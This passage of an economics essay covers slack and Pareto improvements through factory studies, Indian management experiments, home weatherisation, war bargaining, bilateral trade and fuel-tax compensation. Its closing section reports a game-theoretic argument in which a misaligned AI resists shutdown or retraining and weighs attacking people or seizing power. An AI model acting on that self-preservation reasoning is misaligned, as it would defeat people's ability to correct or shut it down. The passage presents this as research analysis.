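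| Operation | Rise in productivity | Fall in labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Moulding railway brake shoes, Burma | 100% | 50% |
| Assembling refrigerators, Israel | 75% | 43% |
| Weaving, Pakistan | 50% | 33% |
| Making furniture, Malaya | 10% | 9% |

Richer countries had similar cases. A study of 600 consulting jobs in Britain found that productivity rose by 53% on average. In Egypt, two oil refineries stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. The less productive refinery then got new managers and began to improve quickly with the same workers.

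Leibenstein later wrote, in a note on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, that X-inefficiency is at times as much as 30 times greater than allocative inefficiency. We should be careful with such comparisons because the small estimates are for whole economies and the large ones are for single firms or even single operations, such as polishing saucepans. Leibenstein himself called his evidence "spotty" and said that nobody had shown the firms to be representative. Some of the gains also didn't last. When ILO advisers returned to factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more, some of the factories had gone back to their old methods.

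### Stigler's reply

Leibenstein challenged a basic assumption of economics, that firms keep their costs as low as possible. His article drew heavy criticism, led by George Stigler of the University of Chicago (Perelman 2011, *Retrospectives*).

Stigler replied in 1976 that apparent waste is really output of some other kind. Workers who slow down produce fewer goods but enjoy more rest, better company or a quieter day. An observer who counts only the goods will call this waste, even though the workers may value what they get instead. According to the abstract of *X-Inefficiency Xists*, a rejoinder by Leibenstein (1978), Stigler also argued that what looks like X-inefficiency is really ignorance and mistakes. Finding out how to do better takes time and money, so a firm that hasn't found out may be making the best of what it knows.

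Leibenstein (1980), in *Microeconomics and the X-Efficiency Theory*, gives an example that seems to fit Stigler's argument. In about 1920, Eleanor Dulles designed an incentive scheme for a hairnet factory in New York. Workers who produced 50% more could earn 30% to 40% more, which lowered the labour cost of each hairnet by 7% to 13%. Dulles recalled that they "really began to put out". Stigler could say that the scheme removed no waste, because the workers had given up an easier day for higher pay.

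If we treat ease and output as features, he is right, since output rose and ease fell. But if the workers preferred more pay and harder work to what they had before, the scheme made both them and the owner better off, even counting the lost ease. It would have harmed any worker who preferred the old pace but had to keep up with the others, and we can't tell from Dulles's recollection whether there were any.

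Leibenstein had already conceded part of Stigler's point in 1966. He wrote that where competition is weak, many people will put in less effort in return for less pressure and better relations with their colleagues. To that extent, productivity figures exaggerate the slack, because they are a proxy that measures output but not how tired people are. In a British review of schemes that paid workers by results, for instance, output per worker rose by between 7.5% and 291%, but some of this must have come from harder work.

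Other cases fit Stigler's reply less well. In experiments during and after the First World War, cutting the working day from ten hours to eight often increased total output. As with the munition workers Pencavel studied, the owner got more goods and the workers got more rest, so extra rest can't explain why the longer day produced less. In a textile mill in Lyallpur, Pakistan, productivity rose by 30% and fewer workers left after relations between workers and managers improved.

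The remaining explanation is ignorance, and before the experiments owners may not have known that shorter days would be profitable. But Leibenstein notes that firms could have investigated this themselves. In most cases governments sponsored the research because of the war, and trade unions and new laws brought about the shorter hours. The cost of finding out does little to explain why an owner would keep long hours after others have published the results.

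### Whether a hidden cost can always be found

We can make "there are no free gains" true of any situation by adding features. Suppose the world is at (2, 2), and we add a third feature called familiarity, which is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if anything does. Every change now makes some feature worse, so (2, 2) is on the frontier. By the same reasoning, the person who sleeps on the floor and two countries at war would also be on the frontier.

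No evidence can now refute the claim, but it is no longer useful, because if every state is on the frontier, being on it doesn't show that a state is hard to improve. If familiarity is worth 0.01, then going from (2, 2) to (3, 3) raises true utility by 1.99 instead of 2. The change is technically not a Pareto improvement, but almost anyone would still make it.

A hidden cost can explain why people pass up a gain, but only if we can say what the cost is and have evidence for it besides the fact that they passed up the gain. Otherwise the explanation is circular. Stigler and Leibenstein didn't settle what would count as evidence. Freedman (2002), in *The Existence of Definitional Economics*, concludes that they mostly talked at cross purposes because they couldn't agree on definitions.

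The commenter who defended the budget assumption made a similar argument from physics, correctly noting that computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

But this minimum is far too small to matter in these cases. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so spending ten seconds deciding to use the bed takes about 200 joules, the energy in a hundredth of a gram of sugar. The brain would have used most of that energy anyway. The sleeper also has to lie down somewhere every night, and the minimum doesn't imply that choosing the bed takes more computation than choosing the floor.

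Larger costs don't rule out a free gain either, because the gain may exceed them. The British firms earned a return of about 200% on their consultants' fees, so they could pay the fees out of the savings and have money left.

### Management advice for Indian textile firms

Leibenstein's factories were not a random sample, and nobody knows how they would have done without the advisers. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, addressed the second problem with an experiment in large Indian textile firms. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared these with control plants. Seventeen firms took part between 2008 and 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

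Productivity rose by 17% in the first year in plants that adopted the practices. The quality of the cloth improved, production became more efficient and the plants held less stock. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had also opened more plants. *Does Management Matter?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2011 working paper, gave an earlier estimate of 11% for the rise in productivity.

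This is better evidence of slack than the earlier cases, because the advice was assigned at random. It also answers part of Stigler's objection, because making less faulty cloth and storing less unused yarn doesn't obviously require workers to give up any ease. Managers may have had to work harder, though, and the 17% doesn't include their effort or the consultants' time, which someone other than the firms paid for. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only 17 firms.

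Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information was the main reason the firms hadn't adopted such profitable practices before. In the working paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) describe modern management as a technology that spreads slowly, and say that many of the firms initially didn't know that it existed or what it could do. Stigler could call this ignorance, but the gain would still be available, because the practices already existed and someone who knew about them could pass them on. Ignorance of this kind leaves slack for an optimiser that knows more than the people it works for.

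*Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports what Bloom and three of his co-authors found when they returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more of them than the control plants did. The practices had spread widely to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms. Plants often dropped practices because managers had left or directors had too little time. The ILO advisers had seen similar relapses decades earlier. Staying near the frontier takes continued attention, so some of the slack may return after people have removed it.

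### Home improvements that did not pay for themselves

Improving the energy efficiency of homes should be an even easier gain. Engineers routinely predict that insulation and better furnaces will pay for themselves through lower bills and reduce pollution. Yet people invest much less in them than these predictions justify. Economists call the difference the *efficiency gap*, and many have explained it by saying people are short-sighted, inattentive or badly informed.

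Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested a simpler explanation, that the investments save less than engineers think. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, which improves the homes of low-income families in the United States for free. The programme pays only for measures that, by its software's estimates, will save at least as much as they cost.

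The researchers couldn't forbid eligible families to take part, so they randomly chose about a quarter of some 30,000 households in Michigan and encouraged them to apply. Participation rose from less than 1% to about 6%. They compared the encouraged group's energy use with that of the rest, and attributed the difference to the extra homes that took part. For example, if encouragement adds 5 percentage points to participation and lowers the whole group's energy use by 1%, the additional homes must have saved about 20% on average.

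That is in fact roughly what they found, and it is a real saving. But it was much less than the software had predicted.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return if the improvements last 16 years | about 12% | −2.3% |
| Cost of avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide | $38 | $201 |

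The improvements cost an average of $4,585 in the homes that took part because of the encouragement. Even if the improvements last 20 years and we discount future savings by only 3% a year, the savings are worth about $3,500.

Families may have taken the gain in another form, by keeping their homes warmer. Stigler's reply suggests looking for this kind of hidden output, and Fowlie and colleagues measured it. On cold days, surveyors recorded the temperature inside 688 homes, about half of which had received the improvements. The improved homes were 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra warmth was worth at most $1.92 a year to each family.

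People can use hidden benefits to defend a bad investment as easily as they can use hidden costs to dismiss a good one. The US Department of Energy estimated that improving a typical home yields nearly $5,000 in benefits from prevented deaths. If that is right, the programme's benefits easily exceed its costs. But Fowlie and colleagues found that the estimate relied on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, and on a series of assumptions to convert the answers into a number of deaths. They gave the estimate little weight because the homes had hardly become warmer.

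They think the returns were low most likely because the software overestimates savings. It overestimated the homes' natural gas use before the improvements by more than 25%, which makes any improvement look better than it is. The way the programme chose measures may have added to the error. If some predictions are too high and others too low, a rule that accepts only measures with high predicted savings will accept too many of the overestimates. This is the same problem as in Thomas's model, where selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error.

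The programme also shows how one household's gain can come at someone else's expense. Part of each gas bill pays for pipes and other fixed costs. These stay the same when one family uses less gas, so the company has to recover that money from other customers. When Fowlie and colleagues valued energy at wholesale prices to correct for this, and added the benefits of less pollution, the annual return fell to −7.8%.

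The offer was still good for the families, who could save more than $200 a year without paying anything. Most didn't take it up, despite thousands of phone calls and home visits. Applying took a lot of paperwork, including utility bills, proof of earnings, deeds and a social security card for everyone in the home. The researchers suggest that families may have found this too burdensome, doubted that an application would succeed or expected little from the improvements. One could test each of these hidden deterrents, for instance by shortening the form.

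These are averages for one programme in one state, so some measures in some homes may well have paid off. But Fowlie and colleagues also cite a study from another setting, in which home improvements produced only 29% of the natural gas savings that engineers had predicted. In both the Indian and Michigan experiments, experts had good reasons for their beliefs, and only measurement showed which of them were right. Together, the experiments suggest that an expert's belief in an easy gain is weak evidence for it.

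### Competition among firms

Easy gains should be especially rare in a competitive market. The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Firms don't have to calculate well, or even try to maximise profit. Some will happen on cheaper methods and make money, others will make losses and close, and the survivors will look as if they had chosen wisely.

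People sometimes read too much into this argument. Alchian himself stressed that firms need a profit to survive, but not the highest possible profit. A firm only has to do about as well as its actual rivals, so waste they all share can persist. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that selection works as expected only if profitable firms grow and keep the habits that made them profitable.

Bloom and colleagues found that badly managed firms in India stayed in business because better ones couldn't easily expand and take their market share. Managers' limited time constrained expansion. In the working paper, they add that it was also hard for new firms to enter the market.

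Leibenstein also proposed that waste survives because each firm reacts to the industry's average cost in the last period. High costs are easy to cut, and a firm that falls behind is under pressure to cut them. As the average falls, further savings become harder to find. As an invented example, suppose each firm brings its costs to 30 plus 0.6 times the last period's average. Starting from 100, the average falls to 90, then 84, then 80.4, and approaches 75. At 75, each firm is doing what it expects the others to do, so costs stay there even if 60 is technically possible.

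According to a blog post on Perelman's article, *“X-Efficiency,” M. Perelman (2011)* (2014), some firms produce half as much as their rivals from the same measured inputs and still survive. The post is sceptical about calling this waste. It attributes the gap to differences in factors such as managers' ability, location, the age of equipment and workers' skills, many of which are inputs that the figures leave out. The forum essay *Why do firms choose to be inefficient?* sides with Leibenstein, arguing that the inefficiency is real and that managers choose it when they face little competition.

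Still, competition probably removes some waste. Leibenstein cites a study in which over 40% of investments in new methods were responses to direct competition or to other firms' example. Strict trade-offs are therefore more likely in an industry with many rivals, easy entry and room for good firms to grow than in a protected one.

Efficiency gains are also more realistic for some features than for others. A firm loses ground to competitors when it wastes things that affect its profits. But if a factory could make its workers' day more pleasant at no expense and without changing output or wages, a rival would gain no advantage by doing so first. The factory can therefore face fierce competition for decades and still have room to make the work more pleasant at no expense.

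### Natural selection

Organisms have been competing for much longer than firms, so we might expect them to have very little slack. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (2012), the biologist Oren Shoval and colleagues worked out what organisms' traits should look like if that is true.

Suppose an animal has to do two tasks, such as crushing seeds and catching insects, and each task has one ideal combination of traits, which we can plot as a point on a graph. Suppose also that the animal does a task worse the further its traits are from that task's ideal. An animal whose traits lie off the straight line between the two points could move closer to both ideals at once, which would be a Pareto improvement. On the line, moving closer to one ideal means moving away from the other, so the line between the points is the frontier. With three tasks, the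 frontier is usually a triangle with one ideal at each corner.

Shoval and colleagues reported such lines and triangles in several datasets, from animal body shapes to bacterial gene activity. If they are right, evolution has brought these organisms close to the frontier, at least for the tasks in question.

The biologist Pim Edelaar objected in 2013 that their statistical test treats the data points as independent when they probably aren't. Closely related species, for example, resemble each other because they share ancestors, so a few families of similar species can form three clusters that look like the corners of a triangle, even if no trade-off has shaped them. The test would then give significant results for triangles too often.

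Even a genuine triangle depends on which traits and tasks the researchers consider, and an organism could be on the frontier for these while wasting energy in some other way. Natural selection also acts only on what affects survival and reproduction, so it can leave an animal with pain that serves no purpose, as long as the pain doesn't affect how many offspring the animal has.

### Fixed budgets and the time horizon

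Even when the amount of a resource is fixed, a gain in one area need not bring a loss in another. A day has 24 hours, so an extra hour for one activity always means an hour less for others, but people care mostly about what they get out of their hours. Eight hours in bed give more rest than eight hours on the floor. When factories cut the working day from ten hours to eight, workers had two more hours for themselves and the factories often produced more.

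Energy and attention work in the same way. The Michigan homes stayed about as warm as before while using about a fifth less energy. In a recommender system, only one item can be at the top of the screen, but a well-chosen item may bring in more revenue *and* keep users more engaged than either of the items that were competing for the place. With a fixed budget of hours, joules or screen space, using more for one purpose always leaves less for others, but trade-offs between the things people value become strict only when nobody knows a better way to use that budget.

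This is more likely for a mature design, since people tend to find the easiest improvements first. A bicycle manufacturer that has refined the same frame for decades probably can't make it both lighter and stronger without a new material. But age alone is weak evidence of this. Leibenstein describes a steelworks at Horndal in Sweden whose output per hour of work rose by 2% a year, or about 22% in ten years, even though it received no new investment and only minimal maintenance.

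Trade-offs are also stricter over shorter periods. Over a few weeks, a firm can't retrain its managers, replace its furnace or invent a new process. Its techniques are fixed, so it can gain only by removing waste it already knows how to remove. A model with a fixed cost function describes this situation fairly well.

It describes the situation badly over several decades. According to studies that Leibenstein cites, between 50% and 80% of economic growth in advanced countries came from something other than additional labour and capital. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, the same inputs would therefore produce 1.5% to 2.4% more each year, and between 56% and 104% more after 30 years. Inventions, education and the removal of waste each account for part of this, but Leibenstein could not separate their contributions.

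So a choice between two features that is unavoidable this year may be avoidable in 30 years. Whether people do better in the meantime depends on who is choosing. A better technique can lead someone who maximises a proxy to give up more of what the proxy omits, as the machine did in the workshop.

The right measure for a powerful optimiser is probably how much searching it has done, not how many years have passed. Human managers took decades to adopt electric locomotives and shorter working days, but a system that can search existing methods quickly might exhaust the known slack in a small fraction of that time.

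## Mutually beneficial deals and what prevents them

People can gain by exchanging what they already have, without removing waste or inventing anything. The critic in the comments mentioned mutually beneficial deals alongside efficiency gains, but deals face an extra obstacle because everyone involved must consent. The person who sleeps on the floor, by contrast, can start using the bed without anyone else's agreement.

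### Gains from exchange

Suppose Clara has 8 loaves and 2 cheeses, and David has 2 loaves and 8 cheeses. Each person's welfare is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses, so both start at 16. They then swap Clara's loaves for David's cheeses, one for one.

| Swaps | Clara's loaves and cheeses | David's loaves and cheeses | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 16 |
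| 1 | 7 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 6 and 4 | 24 |

Three swaps raise Clara's and David's welfare from 16 to 25 each, although the total is still ten loaves and ten cheeses. At the start, Clara has so little cheese that a small extra piece adds four times as much to her welfare as the same amount of bread, and the reverse is true for David. After three swaps, each of them values extra bread and extra cheese equally, and a fourth swap would make both worse off.

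Whether Clara and David start on the Pareto frontier depends on what we count as features. If the features are the amounts of food each person holds, the two start on the frontier, because Clara can have more cheese only if David has less. If the features are Clara's and David's welfare, the two start inside the frontier, even though every loaf and cheese already belongs to someone.

The resource model can describe this case if C measures the least food people would need minus the food available. Giving someone a welfare of u takes at least √u loaves and √u cheeses. Two people with welfare u and v therefore need √u + √v of each food, and ten of each are available, so C = √u + √v − 10. At the start, C is 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, which means a better division could keep both people at their current welfare and leave two loaves and two cheeses over. After three swaps, C is zero.

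This C is strictly increasing, so Theorem 1 applies here too. An optimiser that maximised only Clara's welfare and could move the food directly would leave her at 100 and David at 0. David gains from the exchange because Clara needs his consent to get his cheese.

Clara and David both gain from any division that leaves her with more than 4 but fewer than 6 of each food, so they are not limited to one-for-one swaps. At the lower limit, Clara gives up 4 loaves for 2 cheeses, which leaves her welfare at 16 and raises David's to 36. They both want a deal but disagree about which one, and this can prevent them from making any.

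*The problem with Pareto*, from King's College London, explains that people in a competitive market make a trade only if it is a Pareto improvement. This doesn't mean they make every trade that would be one.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a settlement

War can be a missed deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, both would have been better off accepting the same outcome without a war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they didn't reach a settlement that both would have preferred, as well as why each expected to gain from fighting.

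In his example, two states have $100 to divide. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A wins with probability p, and war costs states A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

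This range is as wide as the combined cost of the war. Differences in strength shift the range but don't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 80%, both states would prefer any settlement that gave A between $60 and $100.

Fearon assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side would rather gamble on all or nothing at even odds than take half for certain, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. He also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In reality, leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, and those leaders may not want a settlement. Fearon considers this very important in practice but leaves it aside.

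Two sides may be unable to settle if they disagree about their chances of winning. If each side puts its own chance at 75%, each values war at $55 and won't settle for less, but there is only $100 to divide. If each puts it at 65%, each will accept $45, so they can settle. With these costs, some settlement remains possible as long as the two estimates add up to less than 140%.

The two sides could correct their estimates by telling each other what they know. But a state that seems stronger or more willing to fight will get a better settlement, so each has a reason to exaggerate. Each knows this about the other, so even a true claim may look like a bluff. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance can explain war only when combined with the incentives that stop states from learning the truth by talking.

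A settlement can also fail because one side would later break it. Fearon argues that this causes preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. In a constructed example, A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner of a war this year takes the money for both years. A's chance of winning is 80% this year but only 10% next year.

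Fighting now is worth $140 to A and $20 to B, so both would prefer a settlement that gave A $150 in total and B $50. Even if B handed over the entire $100 this year, A would still need $50 next year to reach $150. But by then fighting would be worth $70 to B, so B would leave A at most $30. A attacks because it can expect at most $130 from peace, which is less than the $140 it can expect from fighting now.

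In this example, both sides know everything, including that the war will waste $40. They fight because nobody can make B keep its promise. Two companies in the same position could sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it.

Fearon is less convinced that states fight because some prizes are indivisible, since states can offer each other money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, two princes could in theory have taken turns as king, but this would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. In Fearon's view, the obstacle in such cases usually lies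 in domestic politics.

Powell (2006) argues that when a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as a war would give each side the same chance of the prize without the destruction, but it would work only if the loser accepted the result.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. This seems a fair limit on the theory, because states nearly always have secrets and could nearly always break their promises, yet they settle most disputes without fighting.

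### Trade between two people with private values

Private information can prevent deals even where nobody can use force and courts enforce every contract. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove this for a very simple kind of trade, in which one person may sell a single object to another for money. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Each person knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other.
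- The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere within some range. The ranges overlap, so it isn't certain in advance who values the object more.
- Both people care only about their average gain, and a dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.
- Each can refuse to take part, and will do so if they expect to lose.
- Nobody else puts money into the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. To cover every procedure at once, Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a mediator to whom both people report their values. The mediator can work out what each person would have done in any given procedure and apply the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure, so it is enough to study procedures in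 which both people tell the truth.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both people write down a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If both wrote down their true values, every worthwhile trade would take place. But whenever the trade still goes through, a buyer who wrote a slightly lower price pays less, and a seller who wrote a slightly higher price receives more.

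When each responds as well as possible to the other, the seller asks for two-thirds of what the object is worth to them plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of what it is worth to them plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of $20.

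With these strategies, they trade only if the object is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure achieves a higher average gain in this example. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

An outsider could solve the problem with a subsidy. The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer what the object is worth to the seller and paying the seller what it is worth to the buyer. Neither person's report then affects the price they pay or receive. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so the outsider has to add $20, which is the entire gain from the trade. The subsidy averages $16.67, counting the cases where no trade takes place, and no smaller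 subsidy would work. It raises the average total gain by only about $2.60, much less than the outsider spends.

The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. For example, if the object can be worth only $1 or $4 to the seller and only $0 or $3 to the buyer, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Earlier work also showed that efficient trade is possible without a subsidy if people sometimes have to take part in deals from which they expect to lose.

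Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a dollar is worth the same with or without the object. They find that two people can then trade efficiently if their preferences don't depend too strongly on what only they know. In a later version, they report that efficient trade is also possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

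Even when efficient trade is impossible, the losses are limited. According to *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007), private information destroys at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example with values from $0 to $100, a fixed price of $50 would secure three-quarters of the gains, and neither person would have a reason to lie.

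The problem also shrinks as more people join the market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A buyer with many rivals can't save much by making a low offer and may lose the object to one of them.

### Gifts and bargaining power

A change that seems to leave someone no worse off may still weaken their position in a later deal. Suppose Adam owns a rare baseball card that he doesn't care about, and his friend Beth would pay up to $100 for it. If he gives it to her, he loses nothing he enjoys and is glad to see her happy. The gift looks like a Pareto improvement, but it gives up his chance to sell her the card, which he would have preferred.

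If a stranger gives Beth another copy of the card, Adam is worse off even though he still has his own, because he has lost his buyer. Other people's unmet wants are valuable to anyone who can satisfy them, so Pareto improvements may be rarer than they seem.

The same argument applies to public decisions. Suppose a railway station without lifts has a closed platform. Reopening it would help passengers who can climb stairs but weaken wheelchair users' bargaining position, even though it would seem to leave them no worse off. While the platform is closed, they can offer to support its reopening in exchange for a lift.

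One reply is that with many buyers, the seller's loss is small compared with the recipient's gain. Suppose a hundred collectors value the card at $100, $99, $98, down to $1. If a stranger gives a second copy to the collector who values it most, that collector gains $100 in value, while the most Adam can get for his own card falls from $100 to $99. The collector could give Adam $2, and both would be better off than before. When Beth is the only buyer, Adam may lose as much as she gains, leaving no surplus to compensate him.

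This reply works for the stranger's gift but not for Adam's, because if Adam gives away his own card, he forgoes a sale worth about $100 no matter how many collectors there are. The reply doesn't help the wheelchair users much either, because they are bargaining with a single railway.

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline, as with the growing tree. The gift makes both friends better off than they are now, when Adam owns a card he doesn't enjoy, but it leaves Adam worse off than if he had sold the card, as he otherwise would have. Either comparison can be reasonable. But if Adam treats the best deal he could ever make as something he already has, no deal can make him better off, and he will count almost every compromise as a loss. The same objection applied to treating familiarity as a feature, because both put the present on the frontier by definition.

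### Compensating the losers from a fuel tax

Most public policies affect too many people for everyone to negotiate. A government can instead choose the policy with the largest total gain and then compensate the losers, much as Anil could have paid Bala to stop using the chemical. *Pareto Concepts*, a set of lecture slides on public policy, gives the example of a move to free trade in which the owners of capital gain more than workers lose. The owners could then pay the workers enough to leave both groups better off.

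The slides list several obstacles to such payments. The money may be expensive to collect, the government may not know who has lost, the payments may distort people's behaviour, and the losers may lack the political power to get them.

*Pigou Creates Losers* (Sallee, 2019) measures how serious the lack of information is for a tax on motor fuel. Such a tax reduces carbon emissions and raises money that the government can return to households. But households that use a lot of fuel lose more than others. The government can't refund each household what it paid, because then nobody would have a reason to use less fuel. It has to base the payments on other things, such as income, family size and location, which predict fuel use only roughly.

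Sallee calls the gap between a household's burden and its payment the *targeting error*. He proves that the policy can't benefit everyone if

average absolute targeting error > 2 × average gain − average funding gap.

The gain here is the benefit of lower emissions, and the funding gap is the amount by which the burdens exceed the revenue.

The factor of two arises because overpayments count as errors too. Suppose two households look identical to the government, but the tax costs one $150 and the other $30. The government returns the $180 in equal payments of $90, which leaves one household $60 short and the other $60 ahead. The average error is $60, but the average shortfall is only $30. Lower emissions would therefore have to be worth at least $30 per household on average to cover the shortfall. Even that would be enough only if the whole benefit went to the household left short, so passing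 the test doesn't guarantee that everyone gains.

Sallee applied the test to a tax of 10 cents a gallon, using survey data on 197,668 American households from 1996 to 2016.

| Average per household per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Burden of the tax | $91 |
| Revenue | $90 |
| Gain from lower emissions | $8.30 |
| Largest average error that could pass the test | about $16 |
| Average error when payments depend on income, family and location | about $44 |

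The tax fails the test by a wide margin, because 37% of households lose even with these payments. With equal payments to every household, a similar share lose, but their average loss is larger.

Sallee gave a machine-learning method more than 3,000 variables, but the average error fell by only about a dollar. Accounting for the number of vehicles and home energy use reduced the error to about $40, but would also have rewarded people for owning more vehicles.

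Most of Sallee's assumptions favour the tax. He values a ton of carbon dioxide at $40 and counts the whole benefit as going to these households, although most of it will go to people in other countries and in the future. The share of households that lose depends on the size of the benefit. If each gallon does $2 of harm instead of about 31 cents, 15.5% of households lose. If drivers also respond twice as strongly to the price, the share is about 6%, and limiting the most extreme values in the data as well lowers it to 3%.

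The survey relied on people's own reports of their spending. Mistakes in these reports make fuel use look harder to predict than it is, so 37% may be too high. Sallee replies that noisy data would also make it harder for a government to compensate the right people. This supports his claim that full compensation is impractical, but it doesn't make the 37% estimate more accurate. Sallee released the study as a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. In the abstract of a later talk, for EIEE's *SWEEEP Webinar series* (2022), he gives asymmetric information as one reason governments can't target payments precisely. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied the same kind of obstacle.

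Making the tax voluntary wouldn't solve the problem. If households could avoid it by giving up their payments, the losers would opt out and stop paying the tax. Payments to everyone else would then shrink, so more households would lose and opt out as well.

Other policies may do better. Drivers who pay a congestion charge also get a faster road, so they receive much of the benefit themselves. A government could also base compensation on how much fuel each household used before the tax, much as regulators often allocate pollution permits to firms. Households could then gain by using less fuel without losing compensation. But the government would have to convince them that it would never update the figures, and it would need another rule for new households.

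### Possible gains and actual gains

The fuel tax is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winners could in principle compensate the losers. *A limited defense of efficiency against charges of incoherency and bias* explains that such improvements are much more common than Pareto improvements because the compensation is only hypothetical. Sallee doesn't think the existence of losers is sufficient reason to reject the tax. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would accept modest losses for some people to give others larger gains. Sallee is interested in compensation mainly because even a small group of losers may be able to block a good policy.

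In the dispute over the resource model, the exchange of bread and cheese supports the critic. Everyone can gain even when all the resources are in use, and the model allows for this if its features are people's welfare. But the critic's examples of deals show only that a better state exists in theory. Whether that state is in the feasible set depends on what prevents people from reaching it and whether anyone can remove the obstacle.

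A lack of enforcement is sometimes easier to fix than private information. A government can't see how much a household values driving, and a seller's true price may remain private whatever the bargaining rules. But in the preventive war example, a court that could make B pay A $50 next year would leave A $10 better off and B $30 better off than if they fought.

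## Deals between a powerful optimiser and the people it affects

A court can protect a deal only if neither side is strong enough to ignore the court. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't need a deal, because it can take resources from anything its proxy omits without anyone's consent. Suppose instead that an optimiser wants only steel and would like to build a steelworks where a forest stands. If people own the land and the optimiser can't take it without their consent, they can refuse to sell the forest and offer a different site. The forest is then safe even though the optimiser gives it no weight.

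### Trade under law

Optimists think that agents of very different ability can find compromises if they live under the same laws and can make binding agreements. An AI system that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable system would earn more, while an attempt to seize power could fail or be discovered too early. People might earn little from their own work, but they could live on income from the land and companies they own.

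Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop an argument of this kind in detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. In a forum post of the same name, Matthew Barnett (2024) wrote that an earlier version of their article matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever makes it. If it is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals people don't want, the company that owns it will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game, with illustrative payoffs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

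| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

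Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. If people make the AI work for them and it obeys, it must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight, and people must get more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. The total must therefore be more than 4,000. A total of 5,000 could be divided into 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people, but no division of 3,999 would work.

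Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations have. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be worthless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace becomes the better choice for both, provided each expects the other to keep it.

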